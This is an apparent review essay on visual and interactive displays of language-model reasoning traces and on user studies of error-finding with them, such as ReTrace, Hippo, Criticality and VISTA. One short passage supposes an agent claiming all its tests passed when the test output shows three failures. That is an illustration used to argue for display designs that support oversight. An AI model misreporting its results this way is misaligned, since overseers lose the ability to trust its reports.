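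Researchers later pooled 76 comparisons from 26 studies and found that animation had an advantage of 0.37 standard deviations over still pictures. Those studies date from 1973 to 2003, so they probably include some of the unequal comparisons that Tversky and colleagues criticized.

Speed can also be a misleading sign of understanding. Tversky and colleagues describe research in which students learned a computer help system from an animation or from text. The animation group finished the training faster but took longer on the test. A week later, the text group had improved and the animation group had got worse.

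### Lessons from algorithm visualisation

The closest precedent for a played-back trace is *algorithm visualisation*, software that shows a procedure, such as sorting a list, acting on its data. Computer science teachers have used it for decades. Students consistently like it, according to *Algorithm Visualization*, a survey of the field, but the evidence that they learn more is mixed.

In *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness*, Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) reviewed 24 experiments, more than 40% of which found no significant result. They concluded that what students did with the software seemed to matter more than what it showed them. We can learn little about the size of a benefit by counting significant results, and small experiments often miss real benefits, but the conclusion fits the animation research.

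Letting readers control the pace may help them understand. *Effective Features of Algorithm Visualizations* compared several visualisations of heapsort, a sorting method, in two experiments and found that control over the pace was the most important feature. Showing the logical steps was enough for students to learn the procedure. Extra features such as pseudocode might help them better understand the ideas behind it, but that effect was much harder to detect.

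Animations may also help students learn a procedure by encouraging them to predict what it will do next, as Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko found in *Evaluating animations as student aids in learning computer algorithms*. Students who made predictions from still diagrams improved as well, so the benefit may have come from predicting rather than from the movement.

A designer could use this in a reasoning display by showing "120 ÷ 12" on screen 4 and asking the reader for the result before revealing the model's value. A reader who typed 10 and then saw 12 could hardly miss the error. iCoT's buttons only move between steps, so a reader can press "next" five times without doing any arithmetic. Asking for a prediction at every step would be tiresome in a long trace, though, and it wouldn't reveal a missing step.

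### When the reasoning appears

Designers of chat apps have a simpler choice about timing. They can show the reasoning with the answer, after a pause or only when the user asks. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared these three options in an online experiment in which 68 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. The experiment also varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether it came with wording that expressed certainty or doubt.

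In Sun and colleagues' experiment, timing made no significant difference, though with only 68 participants it could have missed a modest effect. Correct reasoning increased people's trust, their confidence in their decisions and how readily they took the AI's advice. Expressions of certainty also increased all three, while expressions of doubt lowered them. The experiment varied certainty separately from correctness, so a confident phrase could make people trust reasoning that was wrong. Participants said they wanted reasoning in steps, with indications of certainty.

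In *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025) had 96 people analyse data with an assistant that explained itself either automatically or only on request. Explanations on request reduced *extraneous cognitive load*, the mental effort caused by how information is presented rather than by the task itself. People who experienced less of this load trusted the assistant more and performed better.

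The evidence for that last link is only correlational, because Sîrbu and colleagues controlled when the explanations appeared but not how much effort people felt they were making. People who were good at data analysis may have found the work less demanding and also done it better, whatever the assistant showed them.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they measured different things in different tasks. Neither involves moving through a trace step by step, so their results apply more to the collapsed panels in chat apps than to iCoT. A panel that people can leave closed may reduce their effort partly because they read less, which is an advantage when the answer is right but won't help them find a mistake.

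### Colour links and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their coloured variables from highlighted chain of thought, a technique described in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). A model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can quickly see which part of the question a number came from.

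To test the effect on readers, the team chose 120 tagged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. It made a second version of each with the same words but no tags or coloured highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
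|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |

The last two rows follow from the team's averages. Highlights made readers about a quarter faster and more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong. d′ also fell, which suggests that readers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since greater trust alone would have left d′ unchanged.

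Part of the difference may come from the time limit. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded their verdict on the answer as "incorrect". This earned the student credit if the answer was wrong and lost them a point if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would produce the same pattern as the table, even if colour had no effect on anyone's judgement. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many verdicts came from the time limit.

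Scores also varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the 6-point gain on right answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 17-point loss on wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. Their figures imply that highlights raise a reader's accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Using each model's accuracy on 17 sets of questions, they estimate an average gain of 3.3 percentage points. On SpartQA, a set of spatial questions that the models answered correctly 59% to 72% of the time with this technique, they estimate that readers would be less accurate with highlights than with plain text.

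For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same figures give this result for 1,000 answers:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, out of 950 | 147 | 201 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 23 | 14 |

Highlights would prevent 54 false alarms but lead people to accept nine more errors. That trade-off is acceptable for homework help but not for drug doses. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way when 5% of answers are wrong as they did when half were wrong. In the experiment with blood cell images, people missed more cancerous cells when those were rare, which suggests that their behavior would change.

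Colour made errors harder to catch here, but Zhou and colleagues' coloured formats did better than plain text. This may be because their participants had no time limit, had to name the faulty step, and saw nine flawed traces out of ten. Their formats also had the other three features, which may have outweighed any harm from the colour.

The wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can fail. In one, a fog bank takes 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model correctly divided 85 by 5 to get 17, then gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Colour shows where the 241 came from, but the reader still has to do the multiplication to find the error.

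In another example, a man has ¥90 towards a festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model worked out the club's share, ¥84, but never subtracted it, and answered that he was short by ¥330 instead of ¥246. The highlights marked the right facts, but they could not mark the subtraction because the model had left it out.

A third question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned kicks of 46 and 19 yards together, then a game-ending kick of 37 yards in a later sentence. The model missed the last kick both when highlighting the passage and when counting, so it answered two instead of three. A reader who checked only the coloured text would also have counted two.

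## Displays for long reasoning: grouping, summaries and editing

Zhou and colleagues built their graph, pseudocode and playback formats for solutions of four to seven steps. With 500 steps, playback takes 500 clicks, the graph's lines tangle, and the pseudocode's panel lists hundreds of variables, most off the screen. Plain text can be any length, but the reader has to decide which parts to read.

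People look for errors in long reasoning traces in different ways. Before Chen and colleagues designed ReasonDiag, they asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find errors in an example trace. One started by judging whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked at the places where the model repeated itself. Four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises. A display for long traces therefore has to show less at once while still letting people read the trace in different ways.

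### Summaries first, text on request

Displays for long reasoning usually use *progressive disclosure*, which means showing a summary first and the detail only when the reader asks for it. Felder and colleagues based ReTrace on a rule that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published in 1996: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand."

Nested groups let a reader find one step in a long trace without reading most of the others. If a display divides a trace into b groups, divides each of those into b smaller groups, and continues for d levels, it has room for b^d steps. A reader who knows what to look for reads only about b × d items to reach any one of them. With eight items per group and three levels, that is 24 items for a trace of 512 steps.

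The saving disappears if the reader picks the wrong groups or has to check everything, since checking everything means reading all 512 steps plus 72 summaries. A summary may also give no hint of an error. For example, "The model converted both sides to feet and multiplied them" fits both the correct bathroom calculation and the flawed one, so only a reader who was already suspicious would open that group.

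ReasonDiag shows every step as a mark on a horizontal line, with a letter for its type, such as a plan, a calculation or an expression of doubt. Readers can filter the marks by type or by importance, measured for example by how much other reasoning depends on the step. Summaries of each section appear below the line, and the original text is alongside.

The mathematics student who traced the subtraction error used these filters first. She saw that a disproportionate share of the suspected errors were in calculations, then hid everything except plans, results and answers. Some of the suspected errors had little effect on later steps and were followed by expressions of doubt. The text there showed that the model had detected impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and gone back to change earlier digits, a pattern that is hard to see in 97 steps of running text.

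### ReTrace's two views

After dropping their node-link diagram, Felder and colleagues kept two layouts. Both show Gemini's phases, labels and summaries.

The first layout fills the screen with four coloured blocks, one for each phase. Each block contains a one-sentence summary, the number of subphases and the range of steps it covers. Clicking a block enlarges it, shrinks the others and reveals smaller blocks inside it. Clicking a smaller block shows DeepSeek-R1's original text.

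The second layout is a timeline. The phases run from left to right along a bar, and each phase's length is proportional to its number of steps. A box above each phase contains its summary, which opens in the same way.

| | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | What each phase did and which parts it contains | The order of the phases and how long each one is |
| Hard to see | How long each phase is, and the exact order of steps | How the smaller parts fit together, and any short phase |

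The timeline's weakness is serious when one phase dominates. In one of the team's traces, checking and refinement took up 88.3% of the steps. A timeline 1,000 pixels wide would leave 117 pixels for the other three phases, including the one in which the model works out its first answer. The blocks would give that phase a quarter of the screen. The blocks seem the better starting point for a reader looking for a mistake, although they need a separate bar chart to show how long the phases are.

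### What ReTrace's readers gained

In the main study, 18 people each read three traces, one in each of the two layouts and one as plain text. The team varied the order of the formats and problems. One problem asked how many years passed between two events in a paragraph of Polish history. Another asked how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The third was a logic puzzle about four houses. Participants had no time limit and could always see the question and the model's answer.

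| | Plain text | Timeline | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary, out of 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Methods of checking identified (median) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
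| Ease of the task, out of 7 (median) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Workload, lower is better (median) | 20.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |

Two researchers scored the strategy summaries without knowing which format each person had used. Higher scores suggest that grouping helps people get the gist of a trace, and one participant made the same point by calling the plain text "a book without chapters". But both layouts include a summary of every phase, written by Gemini. Someone could describe the model's strategy well by combining four of Gemini's sentences, and the scores can't show whether they understood the trace itself.

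The biggest improvement in the table is in estimating how much of the trace the model spent on checking, but it is the least informative because ReTrace printed that figure on the screen. Readers of plain text had to estimate it from the trace. The true share was 65.3% for one of the three traces and 88.3% for another, so anyone who copied the number and dropped the decimal would be wrong by 0.3 percentage points, which was the median error. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the display made the task straightforward.

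Finding the step where the model became confident is a better test, because the answer wasn't printed anywhere. On this task, readers did slightly better with the blocks than with text, and worse with the timeline. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, though. Four people using ReTrace chose a much earlier step, in the phase where the model first solves the problem. One participant pointed out that in all three traces the model had solved the problem by the end of that phase and spent the rest checking.

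ReTrace didn't improve people's judgements of whether the answer was correct, but 17 of 18 were already right with plain text, which left almost no room to improve. Most people can add 48 and 24, so they could judge that answer without reading the reasoning. Felder and colleagues also used the traces as DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, without planting errors. Their study is therefore evidence about how well people follow a long trace, and doesn't show whether grouping helps them find a mistake in one.

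Participants rated the blocks significantly less demanding than plain text on a standard workload questionnaire, and the timeline significantly easier on a separate one-question rating. Neither layout saved a significant amount of time. The team suggests that people spent time exploring an unfamiliar screen, or that clicking took as long as scrolling. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of ReTrace's layouts.

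People also rated the logic of the reasoning slightly higher in the blocks (median 5 out of 5) than in the other two formats (median 4). Felder and colleagues count this in ReTrace's favour, but the underlying reasoning was the same in every format, so the higher rating could equally mean that a tidy layout makes reasoning look sounder than it is.

### Letting readers change the reasoning

A ReTrace user who spots a bad assumption can't correct it on the screen. Some designers have built displays that readers can edit. An early one, *iToT* (2024), let users steer a model through a Tree-of-Thoughts and grouped options with similar meanings to keep the tree readable.

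*Interactive Reasoning*, by Pang, Li and colleagues, describes Hippo, which displays reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 as an editable tree. GPT-4o sorts the text into topics and subtopics, which appear as boxes, one branch at a time. It also marks passages where the user could supply missing information. If someone asks where to go for spring break and the budget is unclear in the trace, Hippo pauses and displays a question about it. Users can answer or skip the question, and they can edit, delete or add boxes anywhere in the tree.

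When the user finishes editing, the software gives DeepSeek-R1 the revised reasoning as input, placed where the model's own thinking would go, and requests a new answer. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights related boxes in the tree. GPT-4o finds these boxes by comparing meanings, and Pang and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that the box caused the sentence.

In a test of Hippo, 16 people who regularly used chatbots each worked through one everyday dilemma with Hippo and another with an editable plain-text trace. One dilemma was whether to override the wishes of parents in cognitive decline and take over their finances, and the other was whether to confront a friend who helps himself to your food. Participants then rated both displays out of 7.

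| | Editable text | Hippo | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, narrowly |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

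All of these results are opinions. The dilemmas have no right answer, and nobody tested whether people who felt more aware of the assumptions could name them. Seven people felt more cautious with Hippo and seven felt less, which the average for caution doesn't show.

It is also unclear how much the tree contributed. Hippo included questions for people to answer, and the plain-text version didn't. One participant said of the text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but people rarely edited the tree except in response to one. Nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three did so afterwards. A plain chat window with the same questions might have produced much of the benefit, though it might also have annoyed some people. One participant said that so many requests for confirmation made the model seem "not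 that good".

### Steering a decision through its assumptions

In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) describe a system for making decisions based on long documents. They first interviewed five professionals who make or influence business decisions. Three wanted to see the assumptions and alternatives behind a recommendation. One, looking at a range of percentages, asked "how did that number come to exist?" and wanted to see the exact table it came from.

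Their system, also called Criticality, doesn't rearrange a finished trace. It has a model write the reasoning in eight parts, which follow a framework for teaching critical thinking:

1. The purpose of the decision
2. The key questions
3. The assumptions
4. The points of view
5. The main concepts
6. A table comparing the options
7. The inferences
8. The implications

Users can edit each part before the model writes the next one. They can also switch off items, such as an assumption, so that only the remaining items carry over to the next part. In the table of options, users weight each criterion from 1 to 10, and the system ranks the options by their weighted scores. Coloured icons show how each part rates on nine standards, including clarity, accuracy and fairness.

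Criticality also searches the user's document for passages that support or contradict each claim. If it finds a contradiction or too little support, it switches the claim off by default. In the paper's example, a student choosing a career uploads a 290-page report on the future of jobs. The system switches off an assumption about learning technical skills because a chart weakly contradicts it. The student opens the chart, decides that his own situation matters more than the report's average, and switches the assumption back on. A less careful user might not notice that the assumption was missing from everything that followed.

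Thirteen people each made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and produced a written rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which system a person had used judged the Criticality rationales better. Participants often preferred Criticality too, and used it to correct the reasoning as they worked.

The comparison cannot show how much of this came from editing, because the systems also differ in their structure, evidence links and advice. A better rationale also doesn't necessarily mean that a person thought harder about the decision, since they could have borrowed from the executive summary that Criticality writes at the end, which contains a recommendation, the trade-offs and the evidence.

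### Editing a conversation and running it again

Researchers who study models edit reasoning for a different reason, to find out what caused a mistake. *Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA, a tool for conversations in which the model reasons over several turns. VISTA draws the model's steps as a tree of dependencies. A researcher can change something earlier in the conversation and run the new version alongside the original, with the same model or another one.

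The case study in *Beyond the Black Box* uses TurnBench, a test in which a model uses feedback to eliminate options over several rounds. The tree shows that the model ignored one piece of feedback and drew a conclusion that contradicted it. The researcher then edits the history and reruns the session. Zhang and colleagues consider the cause confirmed if the new session avoids the mistake.

A single rerun is not enough for that, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. If the model makes the mistake in 60% of runs with the original history, one rerun with an edited history would avoid it 40% of the time even if the edit had no effect. The researcher would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the mistake occurs. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) gives the same warning about comparing two versions of a conversation. A case study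 shows what a researcher can do with VISTA, but not whether people diagnose more errors with it.

### Long conversations and agent runs

An AI agent carries out a task through actions such as running commands, searching the web or changing files, and may work for hours. Its record mixes reasoning with the results of those actions. ReTrace handles only a single piece of text, and Felder and colleagues expect that displays of agents' records will need a mixture of trees and graphs to show parallel branches, abandoned paths and data passing between tools. Huang and colleagues' Annotrace adds labels to agents' records, and these labels are a starting point for grouping the steps.

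Conklin and North's design is for long conversations between a person and a model, but much of it would suit an agent's record. Each exchange becomes a "Knowledge Card" that holds the prompt, the answer, any available reasoning and the user's notes. The reader can move between four levels: an overview of the whole conversation, a summary of each card, groups of reasoning steps, and the original text. The prototype supports viewing and navigation. The more advanced grouping and the edits that affect the model are still proposals.

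Their grouping rules deal with some of the ways a summary can mislead. If any step in one group uses a step in another, the overview keeps a line between the groups and records how many links between steps it represents. A summary must include the number of steps it covers and any unresolved disagreement. A summary of the Yankees trace, for example, could not merge the early doubt and later certainty into one confident sentence.

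The design also keeps different kinds of evidence apart. If an agent writes that all its tests passed but the test program reports three failures, the reader needs to see that the agent's statement is the model's account and the test output is a record of what happened. Where a layer of evidence is missing, Conklin and North want the display to mark it as missing instead of filling the gap with generated text.

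Even a well-organised record may be too long to check, so they propose ranking the steps by

S(v) = U(v) × D(v)

where U is how uncertain step v is and D is the weight of the conclusions that depend on it. With invented numbers, a fairly safe step with U = 0.1 that affects 40 conclusions of equal weight scores 4. A doubtful step with U = 0.8 that affects three of them scores 2.4, so the reader would check the safer one first. Conklin and North call the formula a design hypothesis and plan to test it against ranking by uncertainty or consequences alone. D also depends on the links being right, which in long traces they often aren't.

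Deleting a sentence from the displayed reasoning affects the model only if the software also builds a new input without that sentence. The same claim may also remain in a later answer, a summary, or the encrypted reasoning that software passes back to some hosted models.

Companies also have different rules for handling reasoning from earlier turns. Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires the software to return the complete previous message, including its reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 Flash ignores earlier reasoning unless the request includes tools. A user's correction to that reasoning would therefore have no effect in an ordinary chat, but it would reach the model during an agent's run with tools.

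### Better answers without better understanding

Suppose someone reading the flawed bathroom calculation types "check your unit conversions" into the trace, and the model may well replace 60 square feet with 50. Another reader finds the box containing 12 feet and changes it to 10. Both would then have the right area, but only the second reader has found the mistake. A study that measured only the final answer would score them equally.

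None of the studies of editable displays separates these two outcomes. Hippo's users said they understood the reasoning better, but the study didn't test their understanding. Criticality's raters judged what people produced. VISTA's case study measured neither outcome.

Editing could plausibly help people understand, because it makes them stop and read. One participant, who had skimmed the plain text in under a minute, paid more attention to Hippo's tree. Another felt ready to decide without seeing the final answer. That person had understood the dilemma, but not necessarily how the model got from its assumptions to its advice.

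Steering can also give people a poor reason to trust the result. A third participant trusted that Hippo's answer would match their feedback, but an answer can match feedback that is wrong. Pang and colleagues warn that biased input could lead to a harmful answer that the user trusts more.

Conklin and North have planned a study that would measure understanding and results separately. Participants will correct an early assumption that later answers have reused. The team will test whether they can identify the conclusions that the correction affects, then record whether the deleted idea comes back and whether the new answers still meet the user's other requirements. It will also compare editing with sending a follow-up message, which is what most people do now. Because Fernandes and colleagues found that people can rate a display more highly without performing better, Conklin and North won't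 count preference as success. They say a negligible benefit in a large enough study would weaken the case for their design, even if people like using it.

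## Experiments that compare the formats

Two experiments planted errors in reasoning and asked people to find them. Their results seem to conflict, but the two teams changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. Students checked school maths more accurately with a graph, pseudocode or playback than with plain text, which suggests that structure helps. Lim and colleagues changed how the model organised its reasoning and kept the display the same. They found that people located errors most reliably in a plain chain of thought, and less reliably in most of the alternatives.

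### Graph, pseudocode, playback and text

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates through class announcements at two American universities and kept the results of 125. All had taken at least one maths course beyond high school. They worked in a web browser in a classroom, and each saw only one format, chosen at random.

Every student judged ten worked solutions. One was correct, and each of the others had a different kind of error: a bad calculation, a miscount, a wrong value from the question, a contradiction, a missing step, an invented fact, a bad unit conversion, the wrong operation or the wrong formula. Students had no time limit and could move back and forth within a solution, but they couldn't change a verdict after submitting it.

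| | Graph | Pseudocode | Playback | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy | 85.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Localisation accuracy | 85.2% | 80.1% | 79.3% | 66.1% |
| Average time per solution | 57.9 s | 60.1 s | 59.5 s | 64.7 s |

All three interactive formats led to higher verification accuracy than plain text. The evidence was strongest for the graph (p = 0.003) and weaker for pseudocode (p = 0.023), while playback only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The team's effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen graph user would outscore a randomly chosen text reader about three times in four, counting ties as half, and that a playback user would do so about two times in three.

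The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. Graph users correctly judged an average of 0.5 more solutions out of ten than playback users. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the interactive pages work better than the text page, but very little that a graph works better than playback or pseudocode.

### What the text page lacked

The text page set out the solution in steps, with the formulas and calculations aligned. Besides its boxes and lines, the graph page had a summary of the quantities, matching colours, a panel that kept the question in view, and buttons, none of which were on the text page.

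Playback shows ordinary sentences with these extras added, so its results give a rough idea of how much the extras matter. Accuracy was 7 points higher with playback than with text, and another 5 points higher with the graph. For localisation, the differences were 13 and 6 points. If these figures are right, most of the graph's advantage over text came from features that have nothing to do with graphs. But they are only estimates, and the differences between playback and the graph could be due to chance. A fifth group reading ordinary text with the summary, the colours and the question alongside would have tested this directly.

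Readers scored higher with the interactive formats than with text on most of the nine kinds of error, and Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit is general. They may be right, but the difference wasn't significant for any single kind, so the results can't show whether a graph helps more with, say, a bad conversion than with a missing step.

### Nine flawed solutions out of ten

A student who clicked "incorrect" ten times would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. So it matters whether the interactive formats made students better at finding errors or just more likely to click "incorrect".

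Graph users caught more errors than text readers, regardless of how either group judged the one correct solution among the ten. Graph users averaged 8.56 correct verdicts out of ten, so even if all of them accepted the correct solution, they caught at least 84% of the nine flawed ones. Text readers averaged 7.35, so even if all of them rejected the correct solution, they caught at most 82%. The same calculation is inconclusive for pseudocode and playback.

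A more suspicious reader would also catch more errors. The localisation scores rule out blind guessing, because someone picking a step at random from a solution of four to seven steps would be right at most a quarter of the time. But higher scores could still come from a greater willingness to report doubts. If two students both doubt the step that turns 120 inches into 12 feet and only one reports it, that student gets a higher localisation score without having understood any more.

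The false alarm rate would distinguish between these explanations, but each student judged only one correct solution, which gives about 31 verdicts per format. If 6 of those 31 were false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

The experiment measured the false alarm rate least precisely, which is a serious gap for anyone choosing a display for ordinary use. When most reasoning is correct, accuracy depends mainly on that rate.

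Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They say that a balanced test covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions, and that long checking tasks make people tired and careless. They chose ten solutions to keep the session to 20 to 30 minutes.

Fatigue is a reasonable concern, but the students needed only about a minute per solution, so eighteen would have taken less than 20 minutes, plus the instructions and questionnaires. The team also didn't need to show every student every kind of error. Each student could have judged five correct and five flawed solutions, with the kinds of error rotating between students. The team could then have measured accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, as Nguyen and colleagues did for coloured highlights, and used the results to estimate the effect for models with different error rates.

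### Easy problems and expert checkers

The participants were undergraduates, but the problems came from GSM8K, whose questions are written for schoolchildren. Zhou and colleagues reply that they were studying how people check solutions rather than how they solve problems. They compare the students to programmers reviewing someone else's code, and expect their design principles to also apply to spreadsheets and medical diagnosis.

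People who can easily solve a problem have an extra way to check a solution to it. A student who works out that the bathroom has an area of 50 square feet knows that 60 is wrong before reading the steps, and then only has to find where the two calculations differ. Someone checking a diagnosis often can't work out the answer independently. The experiment supports using these displays with people who know the subject well, on short problems with definite answers, but extending that result to medicine is a guess.

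### Speed and printing errors

The differences in time are too small to support the claim that interactive formats are faster, and no two formats differed significantly. The graph saved an average of 6.8 seconds per solution over text, but times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 seconds in each group. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless advertise "10.5% faster verification" on their project page.

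The paper also reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for the overall tests of accuracy, localisation and time. H measures how far the groups' rankings differ, and three different measures are very unlikely to give the same value to two decimal places. Most likely, someone copied one result into the other two places. The value looks least plausible for time, where the averages are close together and no pair of formats differs significantly.

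The localisation results contain another error, in the comparison of playback with text. The paper reports a U statistic of 300.8, but U must be a whole number or end in .5, because it counts the pairs of students in which the one from a given group scored higher, with a tie counting as half. The accuracy results are more consistent, since their effect sizes fit the printed U values and groups of about 31. These errors don't overturn the main finding, but recalculating everything from the original data would be worthwhile.

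### What the students thought of the features

The interactive formats share four features. Students who used one of these formats rated each feature on a seven-point scale, and the table shows the percentage whose ratings were neutral or positive.

| Feature | Graph | Playback | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question beside the explanation | 85% | 79% | 74% |
| Summary of the quantities | 85% | 74% | 69% |
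| Matching colours | 85% | 74% | 81% |
| Step-by-step presentation | 97% | 82% | 57% |

Pseudocode users gave low ratings to step-by-step presentation, which their format mostly lacked. But they had the second-highest accuracy, so revealing one step at a time can't be essential to high accuracy.

Graph users rated the question panel and the summary more highly than other users did, although both features were the same in all three formats. They may have rated every feature higher because they liked the page overall. The difference could also be due to chance, since a gap of 11 points represents only three or four students.

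Each student saw only one format, so the team's statement that users preferred the graph isn't based on students comparing the formats. Graph users gave the highest ratings for understanding and overall satisfaction, pseudocode users for engagement, and playback users for wanting to study maths in that format. Plain text generally got the lowest ratings.

### Six ways of organising the reasoning

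Lim and colleagues used formats of a different kind. Each is a method of prompting a model, invented to get better answers, that also changes how the written reasoning is organised. The bathroom calculation could look like this:

| Method | What the reader might see |
|---|---|
| Standard I/O | The answer, with little or no working |
| Plain chain of thought | The width is 60 inches, the length is 120 inches, and so on to the area |
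| Self-consistency | Several separate chains and the answer that most of them reach |
| Plan-and-Solve | "Find both sides in inches, convert them to feet, then multiply", followed by the calculation |
| Least-to-Most | "How wide is the floor in feet?", then "How long is it?", then "What is the area?", each with its answer |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general method for area problems, then the same method with these numbers |

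GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the same web page displayed it as a list of steps, without graphs, colours or playback buttons. The problems came from GSM8K, from a set of factual questions that require combining several facts, and from a set of logic and symbolic puzzles. The team kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 solved correctly with all six methods, so the test probably favoured easier problems.

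The study recruited its 50 participants from university classes. Each worked on three problems from one of the sets and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. They looked for planted errors in one problem, answered questions about the structure of the reasoning in another, and rated their trust in the third.

The headline result is a contrast between preference and performance. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, chosen as most helpful overall by 26% of participants, but it had a false alarm rate of 19.2% and a localisation accuracy of 57.1%. The plain chain of thought had 7.7% and 95.5%. The counts behind these percentages are small:

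| Method | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Flawed traces flagged | Right step, if the reader picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | 3 of 50 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain chain of thought | 11 of 50 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Self-consistency | 0 of 50 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 of 50 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
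| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 of 50 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 |

The remaining five participants saw no difference in helpfulness. Self-consistency has more verdicts because people judged several chains for each problem.

### Which gaps could be chance

The difference in false alarms between Plan-and-Solve and the plain chain is three verdicts. If people were equally prone to false alarms with both, a gap at least that large would appear about 42% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. For Least-to-Most, which had the highest false-alarm rate, the figure is about 24%. These figures are approximate because the test treats the verdicts as independent, although the same people judged all the formats. Even so, the study gives little evidence of a difference in false alarms.

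The team also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, so the rates don't distinguish readers who couldn't follow a correct trace from readers who thought it contained a mistake.

The preference for Plan-and-Solve is even weaker, at 13 votes to 11 each for the plain chain and Least-to-Most. Across eight more specific questions, the plain chain received the most votes in total. People most often chose it as making the steps clearest, the answer easiest to trace and errors easiest to detect. They also rated it highest for ease of understanding. On these questions, their opinions agreed fairly well with their performance.

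The difference in how often readers located the error is much less likely to be due to chance. Among readers who picked a step, 12 of 21 picked the right one with Plan-and-Solve, compared with 21 of 22 with the plain chain (p = 0.004). Across all flawed traces, including those for which the reader picked no step, readers found the error in 50% of the Plan-and-Solve traces and 88% of the plain chains (p = 0.01).

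Even so, structure doesn't seem to be the cause. Among people who picked a step, 19 of 21 got it right with Least-to-Most, which is highly structured, compared with only 15 of 25 with Standard I/O, which has the least structure.

Verification accuracy also hardly differed between the formats. People correctly accepted a sound trace or flagged a flawed one in 46 of 50 cases with the plain chain, 46 with Standard I/O, 44 with Plan-and-Solve and 43 with Least-to-Most. They noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, but in some they had trouble saying where the error was.

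### Problems with the planted errors

A low score for locating errors may reflect the particular errors more than the format. Lim and colleagues planted errors in six Plan-and-Solve traces, three on school maths and three on puzzles. About four people judged each trace, so two traces with obscure errors could account for eight of the nine wrong choices.

Other results suggest that these errors were unusual. The team asked people who had picked a step what kind of error it was. None of the 12 who found the right step in a Plan-and-Solve trace chose the intended kind, compared with 10 of the 21 who did so with the plain chain.

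Planning may also make the location of an error ambiguous. Suppose a plan for the bathroom says to convert inches to feet by dividing by 10, and a later step does so. A reader could reasonably name either step as the error, but only one would count as the correct answer. In a plain chain, the wrong division appears only once. If this explains the result, the ambiguity is a drawback for someone trying to correct the reasoning, but it doesn't mean that people failed to understand the reasoning.

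GPT-5 wrote a separate trace for each method, so the traces varied in length, wording and detail as well as organisation, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Readers who did better with the plain chain may have done so because its text was clearer.

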